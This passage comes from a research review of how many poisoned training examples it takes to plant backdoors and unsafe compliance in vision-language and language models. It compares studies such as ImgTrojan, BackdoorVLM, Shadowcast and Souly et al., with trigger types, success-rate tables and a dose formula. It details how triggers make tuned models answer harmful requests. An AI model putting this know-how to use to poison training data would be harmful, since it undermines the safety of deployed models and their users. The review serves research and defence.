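If poisoning had disabled safety in general, other attacks should have become easier too. Tao and colleagues tested this on the two LLaVA models poisoned with 92 images. One attack used adversarial images, whose pixels are optimised to make a model comply. It succeeded 20.0% of the time on both poisoned models, the same as on the original model.

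In another attack, the researchers wrote a jailbreak prompt as text in an image. On the role-reversal model, this worked 100% of the time with the prompt used for poisoning and 40.0% with the other one. On the fictional-character model, the matching prompt worked 50.0% of the time and the other never did. The researchers had few images for these tests and warn that the rates may vary a lot, so the 40.0% is only weak evidence of wider damage. Even at 92 times the single-image dose, the poisoned models mostly became more vulnerable to the text they had memorised.

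*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) describes how a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor even in a linear classifier, a far simpler kind of model, so it isn't surprising that one example can have a lasting effect. In LLaVA-1.5, one altered caption apparently trained a 7-billion-parameter model to output a jailbreak prompt when shown one particular picture. The model then answered most of a handful of requests selected as answerable. The evidence covers one training run and one of two prompts. It doesn't show that the model would comply without the picture, that another picture would work as well, or that one image would be enough for a different model.

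Settling the question for LLaVA-1.5 would take little work. If a run is only about 287 batches long, researchers could train a few dozen single-image models, each with a different image, and ask them all the same hundred or so questions. They could then report how many models recited the prompt and, separately, how many harmful requests each model answered.

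## How many pairs do other triggers need?

Tao and colleagues used only exact pictures as triggers. *BackdoorVLM* compares whole-picture triggers with words in the request, small patches and faint patterns, all at roughly the same dose. It covers attempts to plant five behaviours, including unsafe compliance.

### Two hundred harmful answers

The researchers tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 20,000 clean examples of captions, question–answer pairs and dialogues about images. They trained LLaVA-1.5 for two passes through the data in batches of 128. To make the models comply with harmful requests, they added 200 poisoned examples, each with a harmful request, a trigger and a harmful answer. These were 0.99% of the total, rounded to 1% in the benchmark.

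An attacker would probably have to plant more than that. The researchers also added examples with the harmful requests, no trigger, and a refusal as the answer. These teach the model to keep refusing unless the trigger appears, but the benchmark's poisoning rate doesn't count them. If there was one refusal for each harmful request, as the supplement suggests, the attacker would have to plant about 400 examples, or 2% of the training set.

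Unlike *ImgTrojan*'s captions, this poison trains the model to comply directly, so the test takes only one turn. The researchers drew the training and test requests from the same public collection.

Their scoring rule is crude. A response counts as compliance if it begins with the stock phrase that opens the poisoned answers, whatever comes after it. This makes the original models' scores hard to interpret, because nobody had trained those models to use the phrase. Comparing one tuned model with and without the trigger is safer:

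| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, with trigger | LLaVA-1.5, without | Qwen2.5-VL, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Several words | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 1.1% |
| A sentence | 99.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| One whole picture | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| A picture blended over the image | 95.4% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| A small patch | 32.3% | 26.1% | 37.2% | 15.4% |
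| A wave pattern over the image | 31.0% | 28.2% | 34.6% | 13.3% |
| None (original model) | – | 35.6% | – | 7.5% |

Two hundred harmful answers were plenty when the trigger was text or a whole picture. With the patch, the same number produced a gap of only 6 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 22 points on Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also tried to train LLaVA-1.5 to respond to the patch with a fixed refusal or an extra sentence, neither of which the original model ever produced. The success rate was 0.0% for both, so LLaVA-1.5 seems to have learned almost nothing about the patch.

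A failed backdoor can still make a model less safe. If a model doesn't detect the patch, it is trained both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse them, with no signal for when to do which, so it may learn to comply some of the time with or without the patch. This would explain why the patch-poisoned LLaVA-1.5 complied with 26.1% of requests without the trigger, while the text-poisoned models, which were trained on the same kind of refusals, complied with none. On Qwen2.5-VL, the compliance rate without the trigger was about twice the original model's.

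The benchmark shows that a whole picture works very well as a trigger with 200 poisoned examples, but it doesn't test whether one example would be enough, so it doesn't confirm the *ImgTrojan* result. All the poisoned examples used the same picture, so LLaVA-1.5 processed that picture 400 times in two passes. Tao and colleagues' single poisoned image appeared only four times per pass.

### More poison and more passes

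The researchers retested the image triggers on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1,000 poisoned examples, or 5% of the data. With the patch, unsafe compliance rose from 32.3% to 99.7%, and without it, compliance fell to 0.3%. The wave pattern improved less, reaching 66.1% compliance with the trigger and 16.3% without. The blended picture had already worked with fewer poisoned examples, and its compliance rate barely changed, at 96.4%.

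The researchers conclude that all the image triggers achieve consistently high success at 5%, but the wave pattern reached only 66.1%. The same pattern reached 98.8% when the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal. The researchers didn't repeat this test on Qwen2.5-VL.

With the patch as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 therefore needs somewhere between 200 and 1,000 poisoned examples, or 1% to 5% of the clean set's size, to comply reliably with unsafe requests. The clean set stayed at 20,000 examples, so the count and the fraction rose together, and these results can't separate their effects. The larger poisoned set probably reused the same requests, because the supplement describes 200 harmful requests with several generated answers to each.

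More training on the same poison also made the patch more effective. With the poisoned fraction fixed at about 1%, the researchers trained for up to five passes, and the patch's success rose quickly over the first few. Because the amount of poison stayed the same, the rise must come from repeated exposure to it or simply from longer training. This happened only for behaviours that mainly concern text. When the planted behaviour required the model to misperceive the picture, the patch was still unreliable after five passes.

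The finding that 200 examples weren't enough therefore covers only two passes through the training data. A developer who trains for longer could turn a weak backdoor into a working one without any further action by the attacker.

### When a word and a pattern appear together

Some attacks use a two-part trigger, with text in the request and a pattern in the image. In *BackdoorVLM*, the models learned to respond mainly to the text. In all three two-part attacks tested for unsafe compliance, the text alone made LLaVA-1.5 comply 99.9% of the time and the pattern alone never did. On Qwen2.5-VL, the pattern alone worked at most 3.6% of the time.

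The researchers then tried to force the models to use both parts. For every poisoned example, they added one with only the text and one with only the pattern, and gave both the answer the model should normally produce. The success rate of the simplest attack, which paired a word with a random patch, fell from 99.9% to 24.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 99.6% to 76.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. The two more elaborate attacks stayed above 97% on both models, and the text alone now worked no more than 3.1% of the time.

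So 200 harmful answers can be enough to teach a model an image pattern, at least when the pattern is well chosen and the text alone doesn't predict the answer. But the attacker again has to add more data, about 400 extra examples, though the stated poisoning rate is still 1%.

### Fifty pairs that change a description

Shadowcast, an attack by Xu and colleagues, uses an ordinary photograph of a chosen subject as its trigger, with no added word or patch. In one task, the poisoned model identifies Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The poisoned images contain changes too small for people to notice, and their captions match what a person would see, so a human reviewer would have little reason to reject them.

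Xu and colleagues tested eight doses, from 5 to 200 poisoned pairs, each added to 3,500 clean pairs. With about 30 poisoned pairs (0.85% of the data), the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With more than 50 (1.4%), it succeeded more than 95% of the time for the politicians and more than 80% of the time for a task in which the model mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. The model saw each training pair once and was tested on new photographs, so 50 exposures in about 28 batches were enough for it to learn something about a person's face that carried over to other pictures.

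In another task, the attacker wanted the model to describe video games as good for physical health. A model tuned only on clean data already did so for about half the test images, so the success rates for that task don't reflect poisoning alone.

The estimate of fifty pairs applies to changing a model's descriptions, not to removing its refusals, and it doesn't hold for every change of description. *BackdoorVLM* used 200 Shadowcast pairs to try to make models describe cars as bananas, and the success rate was 0.0% on both models. The paper suggests that the method works only when the two subjects are similar, as two politicians are. The swap was possible with 200 pairs, since text triggers produced it 53% to 73% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

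In a third test, published between the other two, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026, *CBV*) used Shadowcast to make four models describe people as dogs, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. The attack succeeded 56% to 58% of the time in captions and 63% to 66% in answers to questions.

The choice of subjects explains the banana result better than the number or fraction of poisoned pairs does. The banana test used four times as many poisoned pairs as the successful 50, and although its fraction was slightly lower, the 30 pairs that gave over 60% were an even lower fraction.

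### Dose results from 2026

Several papers from 2026 vary the dose or report success at an unusually low one. The results below help show how success changes with dose, but none concerns unsafe compliance, so their thresholds shouldn't be applied to harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose fairly gradually with the poisoning rate. Their attack, which alters only the images and leaves every caption unchanged, made LLaVA-1.5 replace people with dogs about 60% of the time at 2% poison and nearly 80% at 4%. They chose 5% because higher poisoning rates damaged the model's performance on clean images.

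*Phantasia* (2026) reports that its attack's success rate barely changed with the number of poisoned samples. In this attack, the model answers a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the user's. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 poisoned samples raised success from 20.42% to 20.51% in captioning and from 73.07% to 73.27% in question answering. This suggests that the attack needs well under 1,000 samples, possibly far fewer. Captioning also levelled off more than 50 points below question answering, so more poisoned samples would probably not have made the captioning attack much more successful.

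*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest thresholds. It studies on-policy distillation, a training method in which a "student" model writes its own answers and a "teacher" model supplies the probabilities the student should have given to each next word. The attacker poisons the teacher, then adds images containing the trigger, without answers, to the student's training data. The planted behaviour is refusing to answer, the opposite of unsafe compliance.

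Each figure below is the average of three training runs. The percentages of triggered images refer to the student's data:

| Teacher and student | Highest dose with no success | Next dose tested | Dose after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 7B | 5% | 3.9% success at 7.5% | 99.1% at 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | 10% | 99.4% at 12.5% | 99.8% at 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | 5% | 66.5% at 7.5% | 99.7% at 10% |
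| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | 7.5% | 72.8% at 10% | 98.6% at 12.5% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 8B | 0% | 34.7% at 2.5% | 97.5% at 5% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 2B | 2.5% | 72.0% at 5% | 85.0% at 7.5% |

For the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA student, 10% was enough with one teacher and had no effect with another. Fu and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop. At first the student almost never starts a refusal, so the teacher can rarely reinforce one. Small increases in the probability of refusing add up until the student begins to produce refusals, which the teacher's probabilities then quickly reinforce.

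The average of 66.5% for Qwen2.5-VL has a standard deviation of 57.6 points across the three runs, which is what one would get if two runs succeeded almost every time and the third never did. Near a threshold, the same dose can apparently produce a complete success or a complete failure depending on the random seed. This makes it a more serious weakness that Tao and colleagues ran each dose only once, since either their successes or their failures could be due to the seed.

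Training time has a threshold too. At a dose of 15%, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL student showed little sign of the backdoor early on, then reached nearly 100% within 300 steps, so an early test would have missed it. Fu and colleagues describe backdoors as spreading more gradually in ordinary distillation, where the student copies the teacher's answers. They also built a version that needed no deliberately triggered images in the student's data, so the student's own poison count can be zero. All of these results depend on a poisoned teacher, which someone who can only upload captions doesn't have.

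Two other papers report high success at a single low dose. In one, *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With 2% of the data poisoned, they achieved up to 98% success on tasks such as making the model misidentify a politician. They used no trigger and changed the images but not the answers or preference labels. The attacker needs a copy of the starting model to design the image changes, which is realistic for open models.

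*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots. With 1% poison, the attack steered robots towards the attacker's goal at average success rates of 75% to 80%. The average was 93.4% when any failure of the original task counted as a success. However, one model failed 32.3% of its tasks with the trigger present even when trained only on clean data, so part of that 93.4% isn't due to the poison. The attack also requires more control than adding data does, because it protects what the model learns from the poisoned examples against interference from the clean ones during training.

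### Why no single minimum dose exists

The minimum dose is the smallest number of poisoned pairs that raises the success rate above a chosen level, with everything else held fixed, so it can change with the level chosen. On Qwen2.5-VL, 200 harmful answers with the blended picture as the trigger produced 69.0% unsafe compliance, which is enough if the level is 50% but not if it is 90%. With the wave pattern as the trigger on LLaVA-1.5, even 1,000 harmful answers produced less than 90%.

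Most of the variation comes from the attack itself. Guo and colleagues compared ten existing attacks on the same person-to-dog swap, at their default dose of 5%. Five attacks designed for image or video classifiers left the captions unchanged and succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time. Four that changed the captions succeeded 88% to 95% of the time. (Shadowcast was the tenth.) Someone who tested only one of these attacks could have concluded that a 5% dose is harmless or that it is far more than enough.

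The size of an image trigger also matters. The dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of TrojVLM, an attack that inserts a chosen phrase into otherwise sensible captions. Trigger patches 5 or 10 pixels across succeeded less often than larger ones, but a 20-pixel patch was effective despite covering less than 0.8% of the image.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, show that a backdoor's success rate depends on the trigger's form even after training. They taught LLaVA-1.6 to describe a small picture pasted into the corner of an image and ignore the rest, then activated this backdoor in several ways without changing the poison. On one set of photographs, the pasted picture worked 92.0% of the time, a patch with no recognisable content 87.7%, faint noise 86.0% and even fainter noise 69.0%. When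 they poisoned the model with smaller pasted pictures, the four rates fell to 72.3%, 67.7%, 55.0% and 37.0%.

The unpoisoned control also changes which trigger looks most effective. An unpoisoned model described the pasted picture 43.3% of the time because the picture was visible, but gave the attacker's caption for the disguised patch only 2.0% of the time. If the two rates come from comparable tests, poisoning added about 49 percentage points for the picture and 86 for the patch.

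How well a trigger works also depends on the planted behaviour. In *BackdoorVLM*, a trigger sentence added to the request produced unsafe compliance 100.0% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL with about 1% of the training data poisoned. At a similar dose, the same trigger replaced cars with bananas only 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% without the trigger. Unsafe compliance seems to be one of the easier behaviours to plant, perhaps because the models can already answer harmful requests and only need to stop refusing. Word-swapping experiments may therefore overstate how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant it.

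Researchers who need working backdoors adjust the dose. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), a study of defences, tuned models on 3,000 examples per attack and poisoned 10% of them by default, or about 300. It used a higher dose for combinations of attack, model and dataset that didn't work well enough at the default. *BackdoorVLM* used less poison, with 200 harmful answers and a tenth of the default poisoning rate.

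## What if the poison has no trigger?

An attacker can also add pairs with harmful answers and no trigger, to make the model less safe for everyone without anyone having to send it a particular picture or word. Researchers have studied this less in vision-language models. Jian and Yang sort earlier attacks on training data into two groups, backdoors and stealthy image–text pairs like Shadowcast's, and neither is designed to make a model less safe in general.

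Leaving out the trigger also rules out the no-trigger control, so the poison's effect only shows up against a second model trained without it.

### Stereotyped answers about faces

The most direct experiment is in Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (February 2026). They tuned Gemma3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on their own dataset of about 1,800 pairs. Each pair has a photograph of a face, a leading question about the person, an answer full of racial stereotypes, and a safe answer that declines to judge the person by appearance.

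Each run made one pass through 1,500 examples. The researchers then tested the model on 250 everyday questions about ordinary photographs and on 150 text-only questions about general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The tuned models gave hostile or prejudiced answers to these questions too. This spread from one narrow kind of harmful training to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. Researchers first noticed it in language models trained to write insecure code.

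To vary the dose, Gulati and Raval replaced part of the harmful data with harmless examples. The total apparently stayed at 1,500, which gives these counts:

| Harmful share | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Misalignment score, image-and-text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tuning | 0 | 0 | 1.37 ± 0.33 |
| 10% | 150 | 1,350 | 39.12 ± 1.51 |
| 25% | 375 | 1,125 | in a chart only |
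| 50% | 750 | 750 | in a chart only |
| 75% | 1,125 | 375 | in a chart only |
| 100% | 1,500 | 0 | 70.71 ± 1.22 |

Gulati and Raval conclude that even a small amount of poison does a lot of damage, because ten times as much harmful data less than doubled the score. But the score for 10% harmful data is doubtful, because they report exactly the same result, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different model, which they trained on 100% harmful data with much smaller LoRA matrices (rank 8 instead of 128). A match to two decimal places in both the score and its margin looks like a copying mistake rather than a coincidence, and the text doesn't show which of the two results is right.

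Even if the figure is correct, the count and the fraction rose together, as they did in *ImgTrojan*, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. In LLaVA-1.5's mixture of 665,000 examples, 150 harmful pairs would be about 0.02%, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do there. "Small" is also relative, since the lowest dose here is about 900 times the fraction in Tao and colleagues' single-image run.

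### Why a score of 39 isn't a rate of 39%

The misalignment score measures how bad a model's worst answers are on average, not how often an attack succeeds. For each question, Gulati and Raval sampled three answers, had another model (GLM-4.6V) score each for misalignment from 0 to 100, and kept the highest score, then averaged these over all the questions. An average of 39 could mean mildly worrying answers to every question or terrible answers to a minority of them. A model that scored 100 on 15% of its answers and 0 on the rest would average about 39, because about 39% of questions would get at least one bad answer in three tries. Averaging all three answers instead lowers the score at the full dose from 70.71 to 55.23.

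The test questions are also harmless, so the model had nothing to refuse. The experiment therefore measures how far bad behaviour spread, not how often the model complies with harmful requests, and its scores shouldn't be compared directly with the percentages from *ImgTrojan* or *BackdoorVLM*.

Some of the score may not reflect harm. The judge is told to count misdescribing the image as misalignment and to choose the higher band when in doubt. In one example, the model invented a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the answer scored 95. Studies of language models often guard against this by counting only answers that are both misaligned and coherent, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) does.

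### With and without a picture

The fully poisoned model scored 70.71 on questions with images but only 41.19 on text-only questions. With the smallest LoRA matrices, the scores were 39.12 and 1.19, if the 39.12 belongs to this model and not to the 10% mixture. A text-only test would then have found almost nothing. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can badly underestimate the damage to a vision-language model.

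The practical advice seems right, since a developer who tests only with text could miss most of the change. The explanation is less certain, because all the harmful training examples included a picture and the two tests asked different questions, so the image test may have looked more like the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that changing the format of the training prompts while keeping their content reduced the effect in language models by 52.5% on average. Asking the same questions with and without a picture would be a fairer comparison.

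### How much safety goes without any poison

Gulati and Raval's baseline of 1.37 comes from the original Gemma model. They didn't train a model on 1,500 harmless examples with the same settings, so it isn't clear how much of the rise to 39.12 came from the harmful pairs. They report harmless tuning only after the poisoning, when training on about 2,000 safe examples lowered the fully poisoned model's score from 70.71 to 40.79.

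Tuning on harmless data can by itself make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attached an image encoder to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tuned the model for one pass over LLaVA's instruction data. GPT-4 placed none of the model's answers to 330 harmful requests in the most harmful category before tuning, and 18.8% of them afterwards.

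Unsafe examples in LLaVA's data could have caused part of that. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore removed every text and image that automatic classifiers had flagged and trained on the rest. They started from the same Llama-2 model, and attack success on text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of their test requests came from a set called WildJailbreak. On the other set, SorryBench, attack success rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, which is closer to the result of Qi and colleagues.

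Newer models have the same problem. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that the released version of Qwen2-VL-7B failed to refuse 0.38% of harmful queries, but this rose to 45.38% after general-purpose tuning that changed only its language model. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compared five multimodal models tuned to reason step by step with the four models they came from. Attack success on the final answers was about 26 percentage points higher in the reasoning models. In text-only work, *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests after tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset.

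The tuned models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts were still easy to separate using language models' internal activations after harmless tuning, but the models' tendency to comply had grown. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that take sound as input.

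There is no standard amount to subtract, because the loss of safety depends on the data and settings, and tuning sometimes makes a model safer. In *ImgTrojan*, tuning on clean captions lowered unsafe compliance. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered attack success on models including Qwen3-VL-8B by training them on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about 700 menacing pictures, with no refusals in the data. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical tuning made some models safer and others less safe.

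The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, also affects how much safety a model loses. *DataRx* (2026) raised it from 0.00002 to 0.0002 and found a substantially larger loss of safety on most tasks in all three language models tested. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made tuning on harmless data more damaging. Gulati and Raval used a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of four, so harmless data alone might well have done damage in their set-up.

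### An accidental dose of 247 examples

The 247 unsafe examples that Zong and colleagues found in LLaVA's training data amount to an accidental, untriggered poison. They make up about 0.04% of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's mixture. Removing them had a modest effect on the fully tuned 7-billion-parameter model, but Zong and colleagues also trained LoRA versions, where it made a larger difference:

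| Model | AdvBench, harmful requests not refused | XSTest, unsafe questions not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before image training | 3.28% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, all data | 10.62% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, 247 examples removed | 5.96% | 21.5% |

This is the subtraction that Gulati and Raval's experiment lacks. On XSTest, the model trained on all the data is 21.5 points worse than Vicuna, and it would be easy to blame the unsafe examples for the whole difference. But the cleaned model is already 12 points worse than Vicuna, so the 247 examples account for only the remainder:

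$$(31.0 - 9.5) - (21.5 - 9.5) = 9.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

On AdvBench, the same calculation gives 4.7 points out of a total rise of 7.3.

A very small untriggered dose may have had a real effect here, though the evidence is thin. XSTest has 200 unsafe questions, so 9.5 points is 19 answers, and the table has only one model per row. The classifier probably missed some unsafe examples, which would make the true dose larger. Some of the 247 examples are probably text-only chats, since LLaVA-1.5's data includes a collection of those. The scoring is also a problem, because matching stock phrases undercounts refusals in tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style, according to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026). Part of the apparent drop in refusals since Vicuna may therefore be only a change of wording.

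The choice of baseline matters more when the dose of poison is smaller. Suppose an attacker poisoned the data for Qwen2-VL's general-purpose tuning and the finished model failed to refuse 50% of harmful queries. The attack would appear to have added almost 50 percentage points compared with the original model, but fewer than five compared with the harmlessly tuned one, and a difference that small might be only variation between training runs.

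Some tests leave little room for poison to increase compliance. The unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 already answered 87.46% of the harmful instructions that Zong and colleagues paired with harmless pictures. Poison could add at most about 12.5 percentage points on that test, so finding no increase would be weak evidence that a dose was safe.

A good control uses clean data and the same settings as the poisoned runs. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well language models keep their safety under hostile tuning, includes a control that trains models on 1,350 harmless book passages and searches the same range of settings as its harmful runs. By coincidence, Gulati and Raval's 10% mixture also contains 1,350 harmless examples, and training Gemma on those alone would have supplied the missing baseline. Several such runs with different harmless examples would be better than one, because the choice of examples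 changes how much safety a model loses, according to earlier findings cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

### What an ordinary safety test would find

A developer is much more likely to notice an untriggered poison than a backdoor. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, after which it gave the most harmful category of answer to 91.8% of plain harmful requests, up from 1.8%. They also made a backdoored version by adding a short trigger phrase to the 100 harmful requests and including another 100 examples that taught the model to refuse when the phrase was missing. That model gave the most harmful category of answer to only 4.2% of requests without the phrase, but 63.3% with it. Any standard set of harmful requests would have exposed the first model but probably not the second.

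Refusals in the training data also counteract an untriggered poison, because they teach the opposite response to the same kind of request. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 untriggered harmful ones, the rate on plain requests fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With a trigger, the model can learn both to refuse plain requests and to comply with triggered ones. This difference may partly explain why diffuse changes in language models seem to depend more on the fraction of harmful data. In Qi and colleagues' best-known result, ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%, but the training set contained no clean data, so the harmful fraction was 100%.

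The test has to be a safety test, though. Lee and colleagues found that their model did about as well as the original Llama-2 on general language tasks, even though its attack success rate had risen fivefold. Even a safety test can't show that the data was poisoned, because tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse less, and if the dose of poison were small, this would usually explain most of the drop. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to search the data and train again without the suspect examples, as Zong and colleagues did with the 247.

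## What did language-model experiments find about count and fraction?

Most experiments on text-only models that varied the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the training data found that the number mattered far more than the share. None of the vision-language experiments on harmful answers varied the two separately.

The largest study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly, Rando and colleagues posted in October 2025. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, among others. They poisoned models during pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the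 model on a much smaller set of requests and answers, as visual instruction tuning does with images.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw proportionally more clean data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase.

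The two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. That made 24 combinations, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers tested the models on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what each model wrote next. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, a rise of 50 with the trigger already means clearly worse text. The approximate results for 250 documents were:

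| Parameters | Training text | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. With 100, perplexity never rose in any of them.

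The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or one in every 620,000 tokens in the largest model's training data. Their share of the smallest model's training data was about 22 times larger, yet that model had the weakest backdoor. If a larger share made a backdoor stronger, the smallest model would have had the strongest one.

The researchers tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents but nothing in between, so 250 isn't a measured minimum. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after the model had read roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the 100-document runs may have fallen just short of the number needed. The 600-million-parameter model needed more, about 150 to 250.

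In this comparison, model size and clean data grew together. If larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, that could hide a real effect of diluting the poison with clean data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. Its backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that larger size may help the attacker.

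The runs with half and double the data partly address this problem because they change the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. Perplexity jumped after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three versions of each model. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data, compared with the 22-fold range across model sizes.

### Why gibberish?

Producing gibberish is very different from answering harmful requests. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained will usually continue a harmful text it is given, so it has no refusals for a backdoor to remove. To test unsafe compliance, they would have had to finish pretraining every model and then give each one safety training.

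The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* introduces its results by explaining that backdoors can make models leak sensitive data, but none of the 72 models learned to do anything like that. Anthropic more carefully describes the planted behaviour as low-stakes and leaves open whether the same pattern holds for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. At least one harder behaviour seems to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that no model poisoned with 250 documents ran an attacker's command after further training.

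### What clean batches do between poisoned ones

The case for measuring poison as a fraction of the training data depends on clean batches undoing what poisoned ones teach. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing to train Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model whose developers had saved copies throughout its pretraining. The batches held 1,024 examples each, and some of the examples taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

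Researchers varied the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared. With the number per batch fixed, the model needed the same total number of poisoned examples to learn the poisoned behavior, however often the poisoned batches appeared. The clean batches in between had little effect on what the model had learned, at least over these fairly short runs.

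When more of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers suggest that success depends partly on how many training updates include poisoned examples. A hundred poisoned examples affect only one update if they share a batch, but a hundred updates if each is in a different batch. If the researchers are right, adding clean data could slightly help the attacker, because a fixed number of poisoned examples would be less likely to share a batch.

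In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four of these batches. The last copy was no harder to poison than the first, although it had been trained on four times as much clean text. The researchers used the same learning rate for all three copies. When they used the rates from Pythia's original training, the number of batches needed stayed roughly the same, though the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

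Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, although the models and planted behaviours also differ.

### Harmful requests with a trigger

The experiment closest to poisoned visual instruction tuning used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that already had safety training. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing a trigger phrase with a harmful answer. The rest of the training set consisted of harmless examples and harmful questions that lacked the trigger and were answered with refusals.

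Souly and colleagues kept only questions that the original model refused. Nearly all compliance after tuning must therefore come from the tuning.

The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, randomly mixed in different numbers of poisoned examples, and trained five models for most combinations. How often the models complied with triggered requests depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little even with a hundred times more clean data.

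The models also kept refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and mostly refused even when a request contained a phrase resembling the trigger. The researchers looked more closely at one randomly chosen model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and passed every test without it.

This model refused 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in the XSTest set, compared with 6% for the original. Most of that increase came from the tuning itself, since a model tuned without poison refused 29%.

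### A formula for the dose

To summarise the results, Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to them. With $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the poison count, the attack success rate for Llama is roughly

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With no poison, the exponent $0.86^{\beta}$ equals 1, so the success rate is 0.86 divided by $n$, which is almost zero. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%. As the exponent approaches zero, $n$ raised to that power approaches 1 whatever the value of $n$, and the success rate levels off at 86%.

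Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(0.86/\text{ASR})}{\ln n}\right)}{\ln 0.86}$$

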